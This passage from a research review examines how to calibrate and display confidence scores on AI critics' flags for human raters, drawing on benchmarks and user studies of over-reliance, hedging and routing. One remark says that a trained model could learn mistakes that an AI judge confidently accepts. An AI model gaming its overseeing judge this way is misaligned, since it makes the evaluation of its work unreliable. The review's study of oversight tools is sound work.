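With CodeLlama-70B, the best model at bug fixing, neither conventional score exceeded 0.44 when a revision had to match the reference solution exactly. A tool that used either score and showed only revisions with at least 70% confidence would have shown nothing. With the scores that focused on uncertain tokens, the tool could have used a threshold as high as 0.73.

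Revisions based on review comments were harder to calibrate. When success meant bringing the code closer to the reference solution, the ECE of the lowest-probability score ranged from 0.09 to 0.26. Lin and colleagues grouped similar examples and fitted a separate curve for each group, which brought the ECE to 0.10 or below for nine of the 14 models. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the grouping settings that worked best on the test examples. In a further check with two models, 20–40% of the test examples were enough to find good settings, but a designer would still need to judge that many new cases.

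Critics' flags, like review comments, cover many kinds of problem, so separate curves may help with flags too. The lowest token probability is a less promising raw score for flags, because a flag is prose and an improbable word may only mean that the critic had several good ways to phrase it. Asking the critic a yes-or-no question about the flag avoids this problem.

### Moving a score to new work

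A score that is calibrated on one kind of work can fail on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with 13 AI judges that stated the probability that an answer was correct. The answers covered eight areas, including mathematics, summarization and code. In the main experiment, Platt scaling fitted on one area made the Brier score worse in 34% of transfers to another area. Temperature scaling made it worse in 13% of transfers when fitted on a different area, and in 9% when fitted on just 16 labeled examples from the new area. Part of the gap between 34% and 9% is therefore due to the scaling method. Each area had only 40 items, so the individual comparisons are noisy, but the result supports labeling even a few examples of the new kind of work.

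Rescaling can also make a threshold chosen for the raw scores unsuitable. Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with at least 50% confidence and assigned a penalty of 0.5 for declining to decide. Platt scaling pushed many scores below 50%, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Anyone who rescales a critic's scores should therefore choose its display threshold again.

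### Clean items and base rates

The test must include work without flaws, because a test with only flawed work can't measure how often the critic raises false alarms on clean work. A critic that flags everything would find every flawed item. The proportion of flawed items, called the *base rate*, also matters.

Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed items and 20% of clean ones, and that its flags on flawed items point to the real flaw. Here is what happens with 1,000 items:

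| Share of items with a flaw | Real flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |

*Precision* is the share of flags that point to real flaws. The critic behaves the same way in both rows, yet its precision falls from 80% to 31%. A designer who tested it on the first set would label its flags "80%", which would be far too high for the second. Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of flawed and clean items, while flaws may be much rarer in ordinary work.

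If only the base rate has changed, the confidence score can be corrected exactly. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is flawed by 80/20, or 4. When half the items are flawed, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. When a tenth are flawed, it raises them from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or 31%.

The designer needs to know the new base rate for this. It is possible to estimate it from the share of items the critic flags:

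base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the second row, the critic flags 26% of items, so the estimate is (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 10%. The formula is unreliable when the error rates are estimated from too few examples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied this type of correction to an AI judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalog. One of the judge's error rates on a film dataset was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

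The bigger difficulty is that new work usually differs in more than its base rate. Afrin and Shihab tried a correction that estimates the new base rate from unlabeled scores. It helped in simulations where only the base rate changed, but on real transfers between areas it made the Brier score worse in 49% of cases and slightly worse on average. Checking a random sample of the new work is safer.

### The rigged-backtest benchmark

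A benchmark from September 2026 shows how much a test can miss without clean items. A backtest runs a trading strategy on past market data to see how much money it would have made, and the result is misleading if, for example, the strategy uses prices from the future. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) pairs 48 flawed backtests with clean ones that each differ in a single detail of method. The pairs cover eight types of flaw, with six examples each, and every backtest appears both as a prose description and as code. The clean versions contain proper safeguards, such as realistic trading costs, that a careless auditor might mistake for flaws.

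The researchers used three prompts. The "open" prompt didn't list the types of flaw, the "closed" prompt did, and the "clean-aware" prompt also warned that clean backtests were common. Their main model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and they tested three other inexpensive models on the code versions. A fixed program scored all 1,440 audits. These are the main results for code:

| Model | Prompt | Flawed backtests caught | Clean backtests flagged |
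|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Closed | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Clean-aware | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Clean-aware | 42 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Clean-aware | 48 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | Clean-aware | 48 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

With the clean-aware prompt, three of the four models caught every flawed backtest. They would have scored the same on a test without clean items, even though one flagged no clean backtests and another flagged 38. DeepSeek did better on prose, flagging 18 of the 48 clean descriptions with the open prompt, one with the closed prompt and none with the clean-aware prompt.

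DeepSeek's false-alarm rate with the closed prompt was 21%, close to the rate in the base-rate example. If half of all backtests were flawed, 83% of its flags would be real, but if a tenth were flawed, only 35% would be. The perfect result with the clean-aware prompt came from only 48 clean items, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 7.4%. At that rate, only 60% of flags would be real if a tenth of backtests were flawed.

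High confidence did not rule out false alarms. In one case, DeepSeek flagged a clean backtest for leaking data with a confidence of 0.85, and cited the lines of code that prevented the leak. Ulesov and colleagues found 281 audits with confidence above 0.85, averaging 0.939. In this group, 35.0% of the judgments on clean backtests were false positives.

The 35% is the share of clean backtests in the high-confidence group that the models wrongly flagged. It isn't the share of high-confidence flags that were spurious, which would include flags on flawed backtests and leave out clean backtests that the models correctly passed. The group as a whole could still be well calibrated. At an average confidence of 0.939, about 17 of 281 judgments should be wrong. If the group had contained 49 clean backtests and the models had judged all the flawed ones correctly, a 35% error rate on the clean ones would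 have produced about 17 errors. The same models would then look badly overconfident on a set with more clean backtests.

Ulesov and colleagues also gave DeepSeek different roles. As an "auditor" it flagged none of the 48 clean backtests, and as a "risk manager" it flagged six. Its average confidence was 0.953 as auditor and 0.911 as risk manager. A designer would want lower confidence in the role with more false alarms, although the researchers describe this as confidence moving in the wrong direction. The drop is too small to be much use as a warning.

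The benchmark is small and artificial, and the researchers didn't complete a planned comparison with human auditors. Its false-alarm rates shouldn't be applied directly to critics of chatbot answers or ordinary code. Its design is still worth copying, but testers of scored flags should also report how many flags the critic raises at each confidence level per 100 clean items.

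## Showing confidence as a number, a word or a band

Once a critic has a calibrated score for each flag, the designer has to choose how raters see it. The same score can appear as a percentage, a phrase, a band, a colour or a mixture of these, and each form leaves something out:

| Form | Example for a score of 20% | What it conveys | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "20%" | The score itself, ready for the accept, reject or check rule | How reliable the score is, since "73%" looks more exact than a test on 100 flags can justify |
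| Phrase | "Probably not a real flaw" | A rough likelihood in everyday language | The number, so each rater imagines a different one |
| Band | "Low" | A place on a short scale | Differences within the band |
| Colour | Grey instead of blue | The same as a band, but at a glance | The same as a band, and some colour-blind raters may miss it entirely |
| Combination | "Low (20%)" | A quick impression and the score | Space on the screen |

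Colour can also mislead raters, because many people associate red with danger and could easily take a red "high confidence" marker as a sign of severity.

Showing a band instead of a number can lose raters time. Take the earlier sample of 100 flags, with the scores corrected to 80%, 40% and 10%, and suppose the interface labels everything under 50% "low". This band contains 40 flags with a 40% chance of being real and 20 with a 10% chance. If a wrong decision loses 10 minutes and a check takes 2, a rater who sees the numbers should check the first group and reject the second unchecked, for an expected total of 40 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 100 minutes. A rater who sees only "low" knows that 30% of these flags are real on average, and so should check all 60, which takes 120 minutes.

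Bands lose less useful information if their boundaries fall where the best action changes. In this example, those boundaries are 20% and 80%. But they move to 10% and 90% if a wrong decision wastes 20 minutes, so no single set of bands suits both minor and critical flaws. Printing the percentage next to the band, as Google DeepMind did in its fact-checking experiments, avoids the problem.

### How people read probability words

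The best-known research on probability words is about climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses a fixed list of phrases to express probability. Verma, Howgego and Padma give the official meanings in a report for the news site SciDev.Net. "Virtually certain" means more than 99%, "very likely" more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%.

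In 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published a test of these phrases on more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. They randomly gave participants either the phrases alone or the phrases with the official range in brackets. According to Fordham University, where Budescu worked, only a small minority interpreted "very likely" in one of the sentences as the IPCC intended, and the vast majority took it to mean around 70%.

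Readers generally read the phrases as closer to 50% than intended. With flags, this would cause unnecessary checks. In the example above, a rater should accept a flag with a 95% chance of being real, but would check it if they read "very likely" as 70%.

People also disagree about what probability words mean. In earlier research, some put an "unlikely" event at 5% and others at 50%. Two raters who see the same phrase may therefore treat a flag differently, which adds noise when a company pools their grades.

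Printing the range next to the phrase helped considerably. Fordham University reported that it doubled the share of readings that agreed with the IPCC's definitions for the most extreme phrases. The number's position matters too. The IPCC already explains its ranges at the start of its reports and readers still misinterpret the phrases, so a definition on a help page is unlikely to work much better for raters. A critic can also be more precise than the IPCC by printing the score itself. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

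The participants in this study were members of the public interpreting isolated sentences, whereas raters see many flags and might learn what a phrase means if they find out which flags were real. Printing the number is still simpler than relying on raters to learn what the phrase means.

Phrases that seem interchangeable can have very different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. People relied on the answer 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". The figure was only 4% after "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's", although someone who is 95% sure could honestly say "I'm not 100% sure". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit 25 responses per phrase, so small differences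 between phrases may be chance. The large differences are a good reason not to let a critic choose its own phrases. A designer who wants to show confidence in words should fix a short list of phrases and match each to a range of scores.

### Hedges in a model's answers

Language models can also express doubt in the text itself, and small changes in wording matter there too. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the questions. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

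| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges reduced agreement and increased accuracy, and both effects were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant, possibly because people interpreted the two kinds of hedge differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group and 7.4% of the impersonal group mentioned the system's own limitations. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. This ambiguity could be worse for flags, because "It's unclear whether this check works" might sound like criticism of the code rather than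 doubt about the flag.

The researchers placed the hedges in this experiment at random, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong. They helped because the AI was wrong so often that almost any extra caution improved accuracy. In the first-person group, accuracy on the AI's wrong answers was 52.0% with a hedge and 43.6% without one. On its right answers, it was 89.2% with a hedge and 92.2% without. If these differences held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, a random first-person hedge would lower accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The same calculation for impersonal hedges gives a loss of 9 points. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a critic should hedge only where its calibrated score is low.

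People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges). A company might accept this reluctance from contractors, who have to use the tool anyway, but engineers can switch it off.

Without deliberate hedges, a model's text gives readers little idea of when to doubt it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers from older models, including GPT-3.5, and estimate the chance that each was right. The participants didn't see the models' confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. That confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUROC of only 0.59 to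 0.60, slightly better than chance.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers. The researchers varied the length of the explanations and worded the models' answers as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and its stated confidence, a difference too small to count as real. The stated confidence strongly affected trust, which was highest for "sure" answers and lowest for "not sure" answers.

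Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence. From the estimates they had already collected, they kept those where the wording happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer with low confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. On the multiple-choice questions, however, participants' own answers were no more accurate, because most participants knew too little to improve on the model. Raters may likewise learn from a score that they should doubt a flag, but this helps only if they can check the flag.

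None of these experiments showed people the same confidence both as a word and as a number, so we can't tell from them which is better for raters. They do show that people take the text itself as evidence of confidence, even when nobody intended it that way.

### When the wording contradicts the score

A critic could write, without hedging, "This check lets any user read private files" and attach a score of 20%, which means the claim is probably false. Such conflicts are likely because the prose and the score can come from different processes, especially if the designer has rescaled the score or taken it from a separate judge.

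They can also arise inside a single model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found two signals in models' internal activity, one that tracks how often the model answers a question correctly and one that tracks the confidence it states, but the two were nearly unrelated. Steyvers and colleagues offer another possible reason. Once a model has committed to an answer, it may generate whatever explanation best fits that answer, which tends to sound assertive. A critic that has started to describe a bug might do the same.

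How raters resolve the conflict is uncertain, because participants in the experiments above saw wording without a score. The effects of wording and length suggest that a long, assertive flag would seem more believable than its score warrants. The labeler in OpenAI's 2022 experiment who took up a critique with a score of 0.04 may be an example, though nobody recorded the labeler's reason.

The simplest remedy is to rewrite the flag after scoring it. The path-test flag could read, "If no earlier step cleans up the path, any user can read private files. I couldn't see the code that calls this function." This wording states the full severity and limits the doubt to whether an earlier step cleans up the path. The rater then knows what to check, which should make the check quicker. A general hedge such as "This might be a minor security problem" would mix confidence and severity again.

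The judge should score the definite claim before it is hedged, because hedging can change the claim. "This function might fail" is true of almost any function, so a judge could give it a high score even if the original complaint was spurious. The rewriting should change only how certain the claim sounds. Long justifications can go in a section that the rater opens when needed, as in Anthropic's hosted reviewer.

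### Deliberately exaggerating the score

So far we have assumed that the number on the screen is the critic's best estimate. Some researchers have proposed adjusting that number before showing it, because people don't use calibrated probabilities as a statistician would.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested advice that looked more confident than it was. The four tasks were to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a comment and a person's income level. Participants answered each question, saw the advice and could then change their answer. The advice, which stood in for an AI's, was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated.

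In an initial round, people changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained a model of this behaviour and used it to find a better way to display confidence. Their formula first converts the score *p* to log-odds, *A* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50% and positive above it. For scores above 50%,

displayed score = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)),

and scores below 50% move down by the same rule. The exaggeration never changes which answer the advice favours. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 1, 60% becomes 80% and 20% becomes 8%.

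The researchers then recruited 50 people for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The improvement was statistically significant for the American and British participants combined.

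The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, while participants working alone were right 64% to 73% of the time. Pushing people to follow a more accurate adviser naturally helps, and the gains were larger on the two tasks with the most accurate advice. A critic that raises many spurious flags would be a worse candidate for this approach. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts.

Their participants also had no option to check. Exaggeration moves every score away from 50%, where checks are most worthwhile. If the screen shows 8% instead of 20% for the doubtful but severe flag from earlier, a rater following the rule will reject it unchecked, because the expected loss appears to be 1.6, less than the loss of 2 from checking. The true expected loss is 4. Exaggeration might therefore make raters more decisive while making it harder for them to see which flags they need to check.

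### Matching the score to the rater's own confidence

Raters usually have their own opinion about a flag, and they may not make the best decisions when they combine it with the AI's score, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) considered decision makers who are rational in the sense that, if they accept a flag at one level of confidence, they also accept it when the AI's confidence or their own is higher and everything else is the same. They proved that in some situations no rule of this kind gives the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated.

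An invented example with 200 flags shows how this can happen:

| Displayed score | Rater doubts the flag | Rater believes the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 of 50 real (20%) | 30 of 50 real (60%) |
| 60% | 38 of 50 real (76%) | 22 of 50 real (44%) |

The scores are calibrated, because 40 of the 100 flags marked 40% are real and 60 of the 100 marked 60% are. The raters' opinions are also slightly informative. But among flags that raters believe, those with the higher score are less likely to be real. This could happen if the same suspicious-looking pattern fools both the critic and the rater. If nobody checks the flags, the best policy is to accept believed flags marked 40% and reject believed flags marked 60%, which gives 136 correct decisions. Hardly anyone would guess this policy, and the best sensible rule, which rejects only doubted flags marked 40%, gives 130.

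The proposed solution is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the rater's own confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the screen would show 20%, 60%, 76% or 44%, depending on the critic's score and the rater's first opinion. Raters could then accept flags above 50%. The displayed numbers would still be true probabilities, and would be more informative than before.

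Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later tested the idea with a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They had 703 people guess whether a card drawn from a pile of 65 was red or black. Players saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, saw the AI's calibrated confidence and could then change their guess. The researchers controlled how well the players' own confidence aligned with the AI's by biasing which cards they saw.

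When players' first guess was not the best one, the groups with a good fit ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the group with a poor fit. Recalibrating the AI's score for the poor-fit group reduced the researchers' measure of the worst mismatch from 0.20 to 0.12, but raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was already the best one and weak when it wasn't.

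Only the 2-point gain is relevant to designers, since they can change a critic's score but can't choose what raters notice in the work. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect that recalibrating more finely, with more data, would have a larger effect, though their correction already used games from 302 additional players. To do the same, a company would need adjudicated flags at every combination of critic and rater confidence, and would have to ask raters for an opinion before showing them the score. This takes time, and different raters would see different numbers on the same flag.

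### Correcting for how people weigh probabilities

Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried to cancel this distortion. If people treat a displayed 90% as 80%, the system should display 90% when the true probability is 80%. Their approximate formula is

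displayed score = *p*^(1/γ) / (*p*^(1/γ) + (1 − *p*)^(1/γ))^(1/γ),

where γ describes the strength of the distortion. With their value of 0.71, estimated from an earlier survey of Americans, the formula turns 20% into 13%, 50% into 56% and 80% into 94%.

In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Different groups saw raw or calibrated scores, with or without the correction. A control group saw corrected scores with random outcomes.

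Calibration alone barely changed how closely decisions followed the predictions, even though it cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Calibrated scores with the correction gave the highest correlation in both experiments. The difference was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with corrected raw scores in the loan task. Reported trust was lowest in the control group and about the same in all the others.

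A higher correlation doesn't mean better decisions. Nizri and colleagues did not report whether participants cancelled on the right days or approved the right loans. The correction spreads the displayed scores further apart, which could raise the correlation even if people weighed probabilities as before. Following the score more closely is desirable only when the rater has nothing to add to it, and a human rater is there partly to catch the critic's mistakes.

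### The case against altered numbers

An exaggerated or prospect-corrected score is no longer a true probability. If a critic displays 94% for flags that are real 80% of the time, a rater who applies the accept, reject or check rule will get wrong answers. Raters who learn how often these flags are real may also discount the scores. The designer would then have to exaggerate more to get the same effect, and raters who discovered this might stop believing any score.

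Vodrahalli and colleagues concede much of this. They agree that their AI can mislead users and state that the method is not currently suitable for practical use. They say they aimed to show that designers should take human behaviour into account. They suggest seeing the altered score as a nudge that helps people absorb what a number like 0.7 means. They also acknowledge that they treated each person's behaviour as fixed and that people may adapt. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration.

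Nizri and colleagues' method has a different defence, which is that the altered number gives people the right impression. This holds only if γ fits the people who see the number. Nizri and colleagues acknowledge that a standard value may not, and plan to study values for particular settings. They don't discuss whether people would adapt to the altered numbers. Their participants did see outcomes, and trust did not change significantly between the first case and the last, but 20 cases with varied probabilities are too few to reveal a modest exaggeration. A contractor who reviews flags every day would have many more chances to notice one.

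The objection is weaker against human-aligned calibration, because Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez aim for scores that are both aligned and calibrated. But raters' first opinions may still change as they gain experience, and the correction would then be out of date.

Designers can also influence raters without altering the probability. The interface could show the doubtful but severe flag as "20% likely to be real" and add "worth checking", using the accept, reject or check rule to choose the advice. This would nudge raters towards the right action, and those who disagreed with the rule's assumed trade-offs could still use the number.

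## What raters do with confidence scores that are sound

Even a calibrated and clearly displayed score is useful only if it improves raters' judgments. The ideal test would give two groups of raters the same flags, show the scores to only one group, and compare their judgments. No published experiment appears to have done this with individual AI critiques. The closest evidence comes from experiments where an AI gave one verdict or probability for each case. In several of them, the AI's confidence changed how much people trusted it but did not make their decisions more accurate.

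### An experiment on predicting incomes

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had 72 online workers guess whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how often people with each characteristic had a high income. They practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw information from an AI, and chose whether to keep their prediction or use the AI's. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents.

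Half the workers saw the AI's confidence in each case, stated as how many times out of 10 it was correct about similar people. The researchers had checked that these numbers matched the AI's real accuracy. They chose cases evenly across confidence levels from 50% to 100%.

Workers who didn't see the scores used the AI's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. Workers who saw the scores used the prediction much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to use it slightly less when confidence was below 60%. The scores had this effect even on workers who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its prediction. Designers hope for this response, but the workers' final answers were not significantly more accurate.

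With only 36 people in each half of the experiment, the researchers could have missed a small improvement. There are also good reasons to expect any improvement to be small.

### Why better trust may not improve decisions

On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The AI was more accurate at every confidence level, though by less when its confidence was low. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people.

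An invented example with 100 cases shows why this matters. The AI has 90% confidence in half of them and 60% in the other half, and its scores are perfectly calibrated:

| Who decides | Correct out of 50 at 90% confidence | Correct out of 50 at 60% confidence | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Person alone | 42 | 27 | 69 |
| Person who follows the AI only when it is confident | 45 | 27 | 72 |
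| The same, but the person knows things the AI doesn't | 45 | 35 | 80 |

The person in the third row trusts the AI in exactly the cases where it is reliable, and still does worse than someone who always follows it. When the AI's confidence score is low, the AI is less reliable, but the person may be no better. The gain from following the confident predictions is also small, because the person would have given the same answer in most of those cases.

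*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes a similar limit, with participants ignoring the AI more on subjects where its expertise added little to their own. On one dataset, they rarely saw the AI correct a mistake they would have made, so they may have learned to rely on it less.

A critic and a rater could easily struggle with the same things, such as an unfamiliar programming library or an obscure historical claim. But a rater who doubts a flag can often run the code or look up the claim, which brings in information that neither of them had. Workers in the income experiment didn't have this option and could only guess when they distrusted the AI.

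Unlike most raters, the workers learned the right answer after every case, so they could see that the scores were reliable. A contractor who grades chatbot answers may never find out which flags were real.

People can also recognize an AI's mistakes without using that knowledge in their own judgments. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and reviewed an AI judge's outputs, some of which contained planted errors. When asked how far they agreed with each output, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct output (17%). Tests of scored flags should therefore measure final grades as well as raters' stated trust in each flag.

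### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues are closer to the work of real raters, because participants judged AI-written text and could search the web. The experiments used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth.

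The AI assistant divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and used the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict, so it could not be below 50%. The scores were fairly well calibrated.

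Ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people each, then rated sentences on which the AI's confidence was at most 75%. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw different parts of its output. Some displays showed the confidence as a band and a percentage, such as "low (65%)", and explained that it could be read as the chance that the AI's verdict was right. All the assisted groups saw warnings that the AI's information could be misleading.

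The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was at most 62%. The AI was right about 60.5% of these, and people working alone were right 67.3% of the time. (One caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but 67.3% fits its other figures.) The table shows seven of the nine assisted displays, with "better" and "worse" meaning a statistically significant difference from people working alone:

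| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change (68.7%) |
| Search results and selected evidence | Better (79.3%, from 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0%, from 61.5%) | Better (73.3%) |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
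| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse | No clear change (69.8%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse | No clear change |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change (64.9%) |

The selected evidence was the only display that improved overall accuracy. It helped raters when the AI was right and did not hurt them when the AI was wrong, perhaps because the AI can find useful quotations and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. The fuller displays helped more when the AI was right, but raters lost most of this gain by following the AI when it was wrong.

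In a further experiment, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Even with this incentive, those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted people on sentences that the AI got wrong.

The scores didn't seem to save time either. Raters took longer per sentence with every form of assistance than with none, and they tended to take longer when the display included confidence scores than when it didn't. They may have spent the extra time thinking about what the score meant, or reading more text.

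### How much of the over-reliance comes from the score

These results do not prove that confidence scores cause over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence did worse than unassisted raters (p = .042), while the effect of the verdict alone was not statistically significant. But both comparisons are with unassisted raters, so neither tests the effect of adding confidence to a verdict. The estimated effects may also have been similar. The verdict with confidence had an effect of −0.356 on the log-odds of a correct answer, and the nonsignificant estimates, including the one for the verdict alone, ranged from −0.172 to −0.343.

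The two fullest displays allow a better comparison because they differed only in whether they included confidence scores. When the AI was right, raters were correct 84% of the time with the scores and 86% without them. When the AI was wrong, the estimated effects imply that raters' accuracy fell from 61.5% to roughly 46% with the scores and 43% without them. Adding the scores seems to have made raters follow the AI slightly less, if it made any difference. The verdicts and the reasoning probably caused most of the over-reliance.

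The analysis also covers only sentences with confidence scores between 50% and 62%, so it can't show whether raters would trust a verdict marked 95% more than one marked 60%. It does show that a low score is a weak safeguard against the AI's mistakes. Taken literally, a score of 60% gave raters little reason to abandon their own judgment, but those who saw only the verdict and its confidence still fell to roughly 53% accuracy when the AI was wrong.

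Flags may cause less over-reliance than verdicts. Someone judging whether a sentence is accurate can copy the AI's verdict, but a rater who sees the path-test flag still has to decide whether the complaint is correct and how much it should lower the grade. However, a long list of flags could suggest a bad grade without stating one.

The success of the evidence display suggests that the interface could show the rater the path test, the line of code that opens the file and an example of a folder name that gets around the test. The rater would then decide whether this evidence shows a flaw. The interface could still include the confidence score to help the rater decide whether to look at the flag.

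### Practised raters

In a later round, Jain and colleagues recruited raters from the same pool, who by then had more practice. Unassisted raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the low-confidence sentences, the evidence display no longer helped, and the full display with confidence reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004).

The full display without confidence had no statistically significant effect, but this again doesn't prove that the confidence scores caused the harm. The simplest explanation is that the raters had improved while the AI had not. Following a verdict that has a 60.5% chance of being right lowers accuracy more when raters are right 74% of the time on their own than when they are right 67% of the time. A company that tests a display on new contractors should therefore test it again once they have experience.

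### Using scores to divide the work

The same confidence scores worked well when raters never saw them. In the first round, Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the majority verdict of unassisted people otherwise. This combined method was right for 89.3% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, a statistically significant difference.

The gain came from the 280 low-confidence sentences, where the human raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. These were about 15% of the sentences, so the 10.8-point improvement on them raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points.

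Routing avoids two difficulties that raters have with scores. A rater who sees "60%" has to guess whether their own judgment is more reliable than that. The designer of a routing system can instead measure how accurate people are at each level of AI confidence and set the threshold accordingly. Routing also keeps the human verdict independent, because raters don't see the AI's verdict.

Using a confidence threshold to decide which cases go to people works only if they are better than the AI on those cases. In the income experiment, the AI was more accurate than people at every level of confidence, so no threshold would have helped. The fact-checking result may also slightly overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they reported it.

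Combining routing with the evidence display raised accuracy to 91.3%, but this experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may explain some of the gain. In the later round, routing to practised but unassisted raters achieved 90.3% accuracy.

Routing also leaves some errors unchecked. The AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, and about 111 of these were among the 280 that people rated. The system accepted the other 125 or so without human review because the AI's confidence was high. This might be acceptable for measuring how often a chatbot makes factual errors, but it would be more worrying for training, because a model could learn to make the kinds of mistakes that the AI judge confidently accepts. Having people rate a random sample of the high-confidence cases would at least show how common these mistakes are.

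A company could automatically accept flags with very high confidence and ask raters to judge only the uncertain ones. The accept, reject or check rule still applies, so the threshold should be stricter for severe flaws.

### Radiologists and evidence counted twice

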